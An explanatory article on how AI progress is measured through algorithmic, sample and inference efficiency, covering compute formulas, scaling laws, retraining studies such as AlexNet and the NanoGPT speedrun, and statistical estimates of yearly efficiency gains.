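# Algorithmic, sample and inference efficiency as measures of AI progress

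## What the three measures are and how they are calculated

Algorithmic efficiency, sample efficiency and inference efficiency measure how well AI developers turn resources into capable systems. A new system usually outperforms its predecessor both because its developer used more computing and data and because each unit of computing or data produced a greater improvement than before. The efficiency measures are meant to separate these two causes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the recent progress in language models, the technology behind chatbots, came from better algorithms and how much came from scaling up models and datasets.

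When AI improves because developers spend more, the improvement stops once their budgets stop growing, and only those who can pay benefit from it. Better methods make the same result cheaper for anyone who learns them.

All three measures hold performance fixed and count the resources needed to reach it. Computer scientists have long compared sorting programs this way, by the number of operations each needs to sort the same list. AI researchers have more often reported the best score so far and ignored the resources used, which makes progress hard to interpret. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives the example of two classifiers that each gain five percentage points of accuracy. Going from 89% to 94% cuts errors by a little under half, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts them about 500-fold. Counting the computing needed to reach an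 agreed score avoids this problem, though it raises others.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

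Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Post-training is everything they do to it afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Some developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inference means running the finished model.

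The common unit of cost for all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Kaplan and colleagues worked out a shortcut for counting them. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N FLOP per training token. With D training tokens:

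Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Running compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the shortcut gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counts the operations in more detail and gives 5.76 × 10²³, so the shortcut is about 12% low. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model introduced in that paper, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the shortcut gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The two training runs used about the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. It also takes a quarter of the compute to run, about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token against 5.6 × 10¹¹.

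The shortcut applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, N must be the number of active parameters. The shortcut also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this omitted computation to the 2N term is the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's internal width. At their text length of 1,024 tokens, the ratio was small for the models they mainly studied. For a model with a width of 8,192, the omitted computation would equal the 2N term at a length of about 98,000 tokens.

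Reinforcement learning needs a separate compute count because the model generates its own training text. For each generated token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate it, another to check it against a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6N for the update. If the model and the reference copy are the same size, the total is about 10N per generated token.

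### Loss, benchmarks and a simple scaling law

Researchers have to measure performance before they can hold it fixed. The most direct measure for a language model is its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the next token of text it has not seen. A lower loss is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08, and a model that gives one in four has a loss of about 1.39. Losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text, divided into tokens the same way.

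The alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly. A capability index combines many benchmarks on one scale. Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model, but their scores improve less smoothly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, measured by a hard metric such as loss, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. Performance rises continuously with better training, while capabilities may appear abruptly.

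Loss falls with scale in a regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts it, and the version by Hoffmann and colleagues is the usual starting point:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β to the results of more than 400 training runs. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term and adding text shrinks only the third, so any compute budget has a best split between parameters and text.

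Kaplan and colleagues fitted a simpler relation for models that split their compute budget well, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Because the exponent is so small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Conversely, a new method that lowers loss by 5% has the same effect as using 2.8 times the compute. Efficiency gains look so large partly because researchers state them in compute rather than loss. Converting loss to compute also magnifies errors, so a 1% error in the loss becomes an error of about 22% in the compute.

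These laws are fitted to experiments and can fail outside the range of those experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as local empirical models because different experimental settings give different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which the Hoffmann formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted. This limitation affects efficiency studies because they often need to estimate how an old method would have performed at a scale where nobody ran it.

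### What each measure holds fixed and what it counts

| Measure | Held fixed | Counted | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | A level of performance | Training compute | FLOP |
| Sample efficiency | A level of performance | Data or experience | Tokens, images, steps in a game |
| Inference efficiency | A level of performance | Cost of running the model | FLOP or dollars, per token or per task |
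| Hardware efficiency | The amount of computing | Money or energy | FLOP per dollar, FLOP per joule |

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured training compute rather than inference compute because they cared more about which systems it is possible to produce than about what those systems cost to run.

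The word "algorithmic" is used broadly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues include the network's design, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, and the split between model size and data. Better training data also lets a model reach a given score with less compute, and most estimates cannot separate this effect from that of a better algorithm. For that reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Some estimates also include post-training, while others, such as that of Ho and colleagues, cover only pretraining.

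Researchers also have to decide which compute to count. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, not the failed attempts and trial runs before it. The choice is harder for distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold saving if only DistilBERT's own training run is counted. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without its teacher, and including the teacher's training compute removes the saving the first time a result is achieved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers efficiency gains from benchmark scores, excludes distilled models for this reason.

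Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. This is counted in tokens for a language model, and in moves or frames for a system that learns by playing a game. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens, so a developer can improve sample efficiency by training a larger model.

"Data" can mean the number of tokens processed in training or the number in the dataset. A developer who passes ten times over a dataset of 100 billion tokens processes a trillion tokens, and D in the compute formula is a trillion. The computing bill depends on the number processed, but the size of the dataset matters more if text is running short.

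Inference efficiency is how little compute, or money, it takes to run a model at a fixed level of performance. It can be stated per token or per completed task, and the gap between these two figures has grown with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such systems need more compute when used. A model with half the parameters of another uses half as much compute per token, but if it writes six times as many tokens to solve the same problem, it uses three times as much compute per answer.

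### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The standard way to express an improvement in algorithmic efficiency is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation for techniques that developers add after pretraining:

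1. Train a model with compute C without the new technique, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old approach would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means the technique raised that score as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues require compute-optimal training at the first and third steps, because an inefficient baseline would distort the comparison. They also warn against reading too much into a gain on a single benchmark. Teaching a model to use a calculator may help with arithmetic as much as a large increase in training compute would, but not help with anything else, whereas extra pretraining tends to help with many kinds of tasks.

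Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. The new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. This notation allows for methods whose gain grows with the size of the training run, which they then looked for.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises a related difficulty. A researcher comparing methods from 2020 and 2024 can ask how much more compute the old ones need to match the new, or how much less the new ones need to match the old. The answers are the same if the gain is constant across scales but may differ if it varies, and people often confuse the two questions. The choice of target can matter even more. In image recognition, changing the accuracy that models had to reach changed the estimated halving time by up to a factor of ten.

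Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen reference date. It puts spending and efficiency on one scale, so their contributions can be compared. If a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of the last one and methods that are four times as efficient, effective compute grows 40-fold. Because the factors multiply, credit for the growth can be divided fairly using logarithms. Log 4 divided by log 40 is 0.38, so better methods account for 38% of the growth and extra compute for the other 62%.

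Hernandez and Brown did the same calculation for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute by their measured 25-fold efficiency gain to get a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, with good reason, because the 25-fold gain came from image recognition and most of the largest experiments were in other fields.

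*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute depends on the chosen measure of performance, so the same model can have different figures under different measures. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the term differently, to mean the amount of research work that AI systems can supply, which is inference compute multiplied by the work done per unit of it. Estimates of training efficiency do not directly measure this quantity, which concerns running models.

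### From a gain to a yearly rate

Suppose that reaching a certain benchmark score takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and that sixteen months later a new method reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²³. The gain is 10²⁴ divided by 2.5 × 10²³, or 4×. A fourfold fall is two halvings, and two halvings in sixteen months make a halving time of eight months. To get the yearly rate, take the halving time h in months and use:

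Annual factor = 2^(12/h)

With h = 8 this gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8× a year. The reverse conversion is h = 12 / log₂(annual factor). Applied to four rates that recur in the debate, it gives:

| Annual factor | Halving time | Compute for the 10²⁴ FLOP result after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
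| 16× | 3.0 months | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

The first rate in the table is the usual round figure for the result of Ho and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 6× as the highest rate that such studies cannot rule out. The last two rates are the ends of the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. After two years, the total gain at the fastest rate is 400 times the gain at the slowest.

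Ho and colleagues' median estimate is a halving time of 8.4 months, which is equivalent to a gain of 2.7× a year. Rounding this up to 3× and compounding it over a decade makes the total gain about three times too large.

Annual rates extrapolated from short periods are less reliable. Hernandez and Brown cite OpenAI's retraining of its system for the video game Dota 2, which matched the earlier version two months later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would exceed 15,000×. They marked the figure as belonging to a different regime because it came from a single team reworking its own project.

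### Hardware efficiency

None of this includes gains from better chips. Hardware efficiency is the number of FLOP performed per dollar or per unit of energy. Engineers often quote the energy version as FLOP per second per watt. A new chip that performs the same 10²⁴ FLOP for half the money does not change algorithmic efficiency.

Pilz and colleagues describe two steps that turn spending into performance. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. When either improves, a given result becomes cheaper, which they call the access effect, and the same money buys a better result, which they call the performance effect.

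Because the two steps multiply, the reciprocals of their halving times add. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in the price performance of AI chips roughly every two years. Combined with the eight-month halving in the example above, this gives 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6, so the dollar cost of the result halves every six months. A study that reported this fall in dollar cost as algorithmic progress would give a rate of 4× a year, when the algorithms alone improved by 2.8× a year.

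The dollar cost of training can fall much more than the compute required. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, fell tenfold. Over a much shorter period, entrants in the public contest DawnBench cut the cost of training to the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That drop reflects better algorithms, but also newer chips, cheaper cloud services, and engineers' success in keeping the chips busy.

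Developers increasingly train with less precise numbers, which modern chips process much faster. This kind of progress doesn't fit neatly into one category, because it requires changes to both the chips and the training software. A count in FLOP doesn't capture the speedup, since the number of operations stays the same while each one takes less time.

### How the measures can move apart

A method can improve one kind of efficiency and worsen another. In the following invented example, a developer has three ways to reach the same loss, and the two formulas give the compute needed to train and run each resulting model.

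| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Running compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| Larger model, less text | 40 billion | 400 billion | 9.6 × 10²² FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| Smaller model, longer training | 5 billion | 3 trillion | 9.0 × 10²² FLOP | 1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |

The larger model needs only 40% as much training text as the baseline, but it uses 1.6 times the training compute and four times the compute per token when it runs. A developer short of text might accept that. The smaller model needs three times the text and 1.5 times the training compute, but uses half the compute for each token it generates. Its extra training takes 3 × 10²² FLOP and each generated token saves 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the savings offset the extra training after three trillion tokens. Both models have lower algorithmic efficiency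 than the baseline because they need more training compute.

Real methods show the same divergence. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, matched the older AlexNet's accuracy with one-eleventh as many passes over the training images, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute. Hernandez and Brown therefore put its gain in training efficiency at 4.3× rather than 11×.

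## Retraining to a fixed past result

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a result that an old system achieved and find the least training compute later methods need to match it. The measure is the ratio of the compute used in two actual training runs, so it doesn't require assuming how the old method would have performed at a larger scale.

Computer scientists made similar comparisons before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic progress in six domains* (2013) compared gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. In a passage that Hernandez and Brown quote, Grace concluded that the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Such estimates required considerable judgement. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much playing strength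 a doubling of hardware adds and attributed the remaining improvement to software.

Grace suggested treating the figures as optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract more attention. A later survey by Sherry and Thompson, cited in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), supports this warning. It found that around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

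### AlexNet-level image recognition

Hernandez and Brown applied the design to neural networks. Their target was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in the field. AlexNet became known for its results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million training images. Their copy of AlexNet put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images, and later models had to match that score.

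For most of the later models they ran open-source code with the settings its maintainers suggested. They counted how many passes through the training images each model needed to match AlexNet, then multiplied that by the number of images and the operations per image. These models held the efficiency record at some point:

| Model | Year | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Total saving |
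|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The 44-fold fall in training compute over seven years means that the compute needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density roughly every two years, would have given an 11× gain over the same period. The two gains multiply, so training a model to AlexNet's level would have become about 480 times cheaper if hardware had kept to that pace.

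The count is straightforward, but it depends on some minor decisions. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and under the standard schedule many models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown switched to a smoother schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy. The measured gain also depends on how long AlexNet itself was trained. It had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

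Models that surpassed AlexNet's accuracy did not always need less compute to match it. VGG-11 had a higher final accuracy but needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's 79.1%. A study that measured only the compute needed to reach this target would count VGG-11 as a step backwards.

Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier, so the compute required halved every six months. AlphaZero matched its predecessor at Go with an eighth of the compute about a year later, though this gain, like the Dota 2 result, was mainly one team's work.

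Hernandez and Brown also thought their method understates progress, because it measures progress only after somebody has achieved the target and so misses the work that made the target reachable. AlexNet was a large advance on the systems before it, and nobody has measured how much compute those systems would have needed to match it. They argue that such first achievements might represent a gain of 100× or more. That is a guess, and retraining cannot test it when the old method would need far more compute than anyone can afford.

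### Contests that time the training

A contest can produce the same kind of measurement with many more people looking for savings. DawnBench set a fixed accuracy for an image classifier and measured the cost of training to it in dollars. Entrants cut that cost 184-fold, but an entry could improve through cheaper machines as well as through better algorithms.

AlgoPerf, run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, is stricter. Entrants train the same models to the same targets on the same hardware and may change only the training algorithm, so a faster time cannot come from a new network design or a better chip.

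In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as they can. A model would have that loss if it gave every correct token a probability of about one in 27. The target comes from programmer Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a February 2025 copy of the contest's page, contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training or test text, but they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

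| Date | Record | Changes that contributed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Newer network design; a faster way to compute attention, which relates tokens to earlier ones |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Lower-precision output layer, extra connections between layers |
| March 2026 | 1.4 minutes | Dozens of small savings, including stored values for pairs of tokens |
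| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | More low-precision arithmetic, fewer layers, a large table of short phrases |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints looked up in a much larger body of text |

The last entry is by Herman Brunborg, whose *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) describes using the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some test passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss is 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain, however, comes from more ordinary phrases.

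This record does save time in reaching the chosen target, but partly by drawing on more text. The table draws on 37 billion tokens, whereas Karpathy's baseline used 10 billion and the record of early 2025 used only 0.73 billion. A model that reaches a loss of 3.28 by looking up phrases may also be worse than GPT-2 at tasks where lookup does not help.

### Turning the speedrun into a yearly rate

The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, for a total speedup of 31×, or about 6.5× a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports 1.6× a year, mostly because it starts from an earlier date and spreads a speedup of about 30× over the seven years since GPT-2.

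The lower rate better reflects how fast researchers discover new methods. METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7× speedup, adapted techniques another 3.0×, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6×. Early contestants were largely applying published research, which took them much less time than the field had needed to produce it.

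A single entry changed even the seven-year average. Calculated the same way, the average is 1.8× a year with the record of 39.9 seconds and 2.4× a year with Brunborg's 6.7 seconds.

A comparison in dollars gives a similar figure. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that matching the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 evaluations cost about $73 in January 2026, against $43,000 in 2019. The cost therefore fell 600-fold, or 2.5× a year. Gundlach estimates that the price of computing fell roughly tenfold over much of that period. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of 60, or about 1.8× a year, which still includes the benefit of better training text.

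Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the compute behind each speedrun record and found that nearly all the speedup came from using fewer operations. Engineering improvements such as keeping the chips busier contributed only about 1.1× over the contest. The baseline was already well-engineered, which left little room for such gains. The estimate also predates the 2026 records that relied heavily on low-precision arithmetic.

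### Small scale and tuning to the target

The speedrun's models are tiny by current standards, so a saving there may not carry over to a large model, though some do. METR notes that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. This cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's replication, a 2.5-fold saving. The small model at that time trained three to four times as fast as its baseline. But Jordan expects that some of the contest's methods won't scale.

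The contest also excludes methods that might work well elsewhere. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by students who set a record of 81.2 seconds, describes several optimizers that failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole run. The students' successful change, a small correction to the attention layers, lowered the loss just enough to let them drop 30 of 1,440 scheduled steps. Without it, the shorter run ended at 3.283 and missed the target. After two years of such tuning, contestants have fitted the recipe very closely to one model size and one target loss.

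Finding these savings takes far more computing than the runs themselves. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, the AI company Prime Intellect (2026) let two AI coding agents work for two weeks on a separate track where contestants may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used some 14,000 chip-hours, and the better one lowered the number of steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. Like the AlexNet study, the contest counts only the final training run, not the search.

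With so many attempts, some apparent improvements are luck. When METR (2026) had AI agents work on the speedrun, the runs by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but retesting showed no gain over the starting point. The contest guards against this by requiring repeated runs, but a researcher who reports the best of many single runs has no such protection.

### How the choice of target changes the answer

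Erdil and Besiroglu make a more basic objection to the design, which is that its result depends on how hard the target is. An old method can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so algorithms look unimportant. If the target is hard, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, and algorithms then seem to explain nearly all the progress.

Suppose an old method's error rate falls towards a floor of 20% as compute grows, and a new method's falls towards a floor of 10%. For each method, the error above its floor starts at 40 percentage points and halves whenever compute quadruples.

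| Target error rate | Old method's excess error at target | New method's excess error at target | Compute saved by new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 points | 30 points | 2.25× |
| 25% | 5 points | 15 points | 9× |
| 21% | 1 point | 11 points | 121× |
| 20% | 0 points | 10 points | Infinite |

Every row compares the same two methods. A researcher who picked the first target would report a minor improvement, while one who picked the last would report that no amount of computing could substitute for the new algorithm.

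Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model fitted to published results to estimate how much the halving time for ImageNet depends on the target accuracy. They measured accuracy as the share of images for which a classifier's top guess is correct, on which AlexNet scores about 63%. The estimated halving time was 7.7 months for a target of 60%, 6.7 months for 80% and 5.4 months for 84%. At 88%, just above the accuracy of the best models trained without additional data, it fell to 0.67 months. That would be a gain of nearly 250,000× a year, which is better read as a sign that old methods cannot reach the target than as a rate of progress.

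These figures are predictions, and the last is the model's furthest extrapolation. Away from the frontier, halving times measured by actual retraining vary less with the target. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months for the accuracy of ResNet-50 and 16 months for that of AlexNet, a much weaker classifier. The fitted times also change little between 60% and 80%. The objection is therefore strongest for targets near the best current performance, which matter most to people interested in frontier AI.

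Retraining to an old target can also fail to show a new method's strengths. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Karpathy shrank a modern image-recognition Transformer to the compute budget of a 1989 network. It performed poorly because its advantages appear only at a larger scale. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore preferred to study models at the sizes their developers had chosen, so they had to estimate the efficiency gain statistically from published results.

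## Statistical estimates from published training results

Researchers can use published results to estimate how fast algorithms improved, without training any models themselves. They collect each model's date, size, amount of training data and test score, then fit a formula that predicts the score from the other variables. If newer models score better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the date term in the formula accounts for the difference. The date is a proxy for everything researchers learned in between.

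Erdil and Besiroglu used published training results to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues adapted the approach to language models. Their datasets end in 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models appeared, so the estimated rates describe a past decade rather than current progress.

### The augmented scaling law

Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D. They assumed that a better method has the same effect as a bigger model and a bigger dataset, and that this advantage grows by a constant percentage every year. With t for the number of years since a reference date, the law becomes:

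L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

| Coefficient | What it controls |
|---|---|
| E | The loss that even a perfect predictor would have |
| A, B | How much loss comes from limited parameters and limited data at the reference date |
| α, β | How quickly those two parts shrink as parameters or data increase |
| a, b | How quickly they shrink each year when parameters and data stay the same |

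Every year, better methods multiply the part of the loss due to limited data by e^(−b). A researcher using the old methods could get the same reduction by multiplying the data by e^(b/β). Effective data therefore grows by that factor each year, and effective parameters grow by e^(a/α). The halving times follow:

Data halving time = ln 2 × β / b

Parameter halving time = ln 2 × α / a

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the reciprocals of the halving times for N and D add up to the reciprocal of the halving time for compute.

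The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, gives central estimates of 0.030 for β and 0.038 for b. The part of the loss due to limited data therefore fell by only 3.7% a year, but matching one year's fall with old methods would have taken about 3.5 times as much data. The parameter estimates are 0.083 for α and −0.001 for a, so the part of the loss due to limited parameters hardly changed. Together, the data and parameter estimates give an efficiency gain of 3.5× a year, or a halving time of 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues report a median halving time of 6.1 months, from refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the dataset.

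### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu used a dataset of more than a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from each paper and left out later re-implementations of old models. Most papers did not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it, mainly from the network's design, the size of the training set and the number of passes through it.

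Their formula predicts accuracy instead of loss. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising with effective compute and the other with effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.5× per year, with an interval of 1.4× to about 10×.

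Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months falls within this interval. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute their faster estimate partly to the fact that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. They also argue that re-implementing old models with modern software libraries gives those models an unintended advantage. This second argument is weaker, because both studies mainly counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time.

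Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory, to divide the credit for progress among algorithms, compute and data. The credit each factor gets depends on the order in which the improvements arrive. Suppose an old classifier has an error rate of 40%. A better algorithm alone would cut this to 30%, more compute alone would cut it to 25%, and both together would cut it to 10%. If the algorithm comes first, it gets credit for 10 percentage points and compute gets the other 20. If compute comes first, each gets 15. A factor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, which is 12.5 of the 30 points (42%) for the algorithm and 17.5 (58%) for compute. With three factors, the same calculation averages over six orders.

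| Comparison | Better algorithms | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across eleven such pairs, algorithms accounted for between 25% and 71% of the improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms and compute had been about equally important overall, with algorithms mattering more in the early years. The shares depend heavily on the pair of models compared. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, researchers added no training images, so algorithms and compute accounted for the whole improvement.

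The data were barely sufficient for this formula. Several different sets of coefficients fitted almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of resamples the fit switched from one to another. Erdil and Besiroglu also say they assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, so their result is not evidence that progress was steady.

### Language models, 2012 to 2023

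Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models, including 25 that they tested themselves. The scores came from three long-established tests of text prediction: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, and Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had a usable score, a date, a parameter count and a dataset size. The researchers excluded distilled models and those that look up stored text, because these probably scale differently.

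To choose a formula, the researchers then tried 15 versions of the augmented scaling law, each with six strengths of a penalty that keeps coefficients small. Some versions allowed progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data, and others let the exponents α and β change over time. They compared the versions by fitting each one to all the models except one, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model.

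Ho and colleagues prefer a version that gives each benchmark its own A and B but uses the same exponents and yearly rates for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Its squared prediction error was 0.048, compared with 0.063 for the same formula without time terms, so a model's date helps to predict its loss. A version with separate yearly rates for each benchmark had a slightly lower error, 0.042, but they did not choose it because it has two more coefficients and does not produce a single overall rate.

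A simpler formula that used total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data gave a halving time of one to five months. But the formula made little sense, because it implied that a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens would perform as well as a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

### Two versions of the eight-month estimate

The abstracts of both versions of the paper give a halving time of about eight months. The first version, from March 2024, gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the NeurIPS abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The same analysis would normally produce a narrower interval at 90% than at 95%, so the analysis must have changed.

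| | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula, median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Preferred formula, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Several formulas pooled, median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Several formulas pooled, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| Several formulas pooled, 90% interval | Not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |

The two abstracts give different intervals mainly because they report different rows of this table. The earlier interval reflects only the uncertainty within the preferred formula, while the later one also includes disagreement between formulas. Ho and colleagues say they also rechecked their data, corrected errors and changed how they pooled the results. They originally combined the ten best-performing pairs of formula and penalty, which could include the same formula several times. In the later version, each formula counts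 once, with the penalty that suits it best.

The earlier interval corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1.8× to 5.3× a year, and the later one to a gain of 1.5× to 64×. The top of the later range exceeds the 60× in the title of MIRI's paper. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest rates, but the fits do not exclude them.

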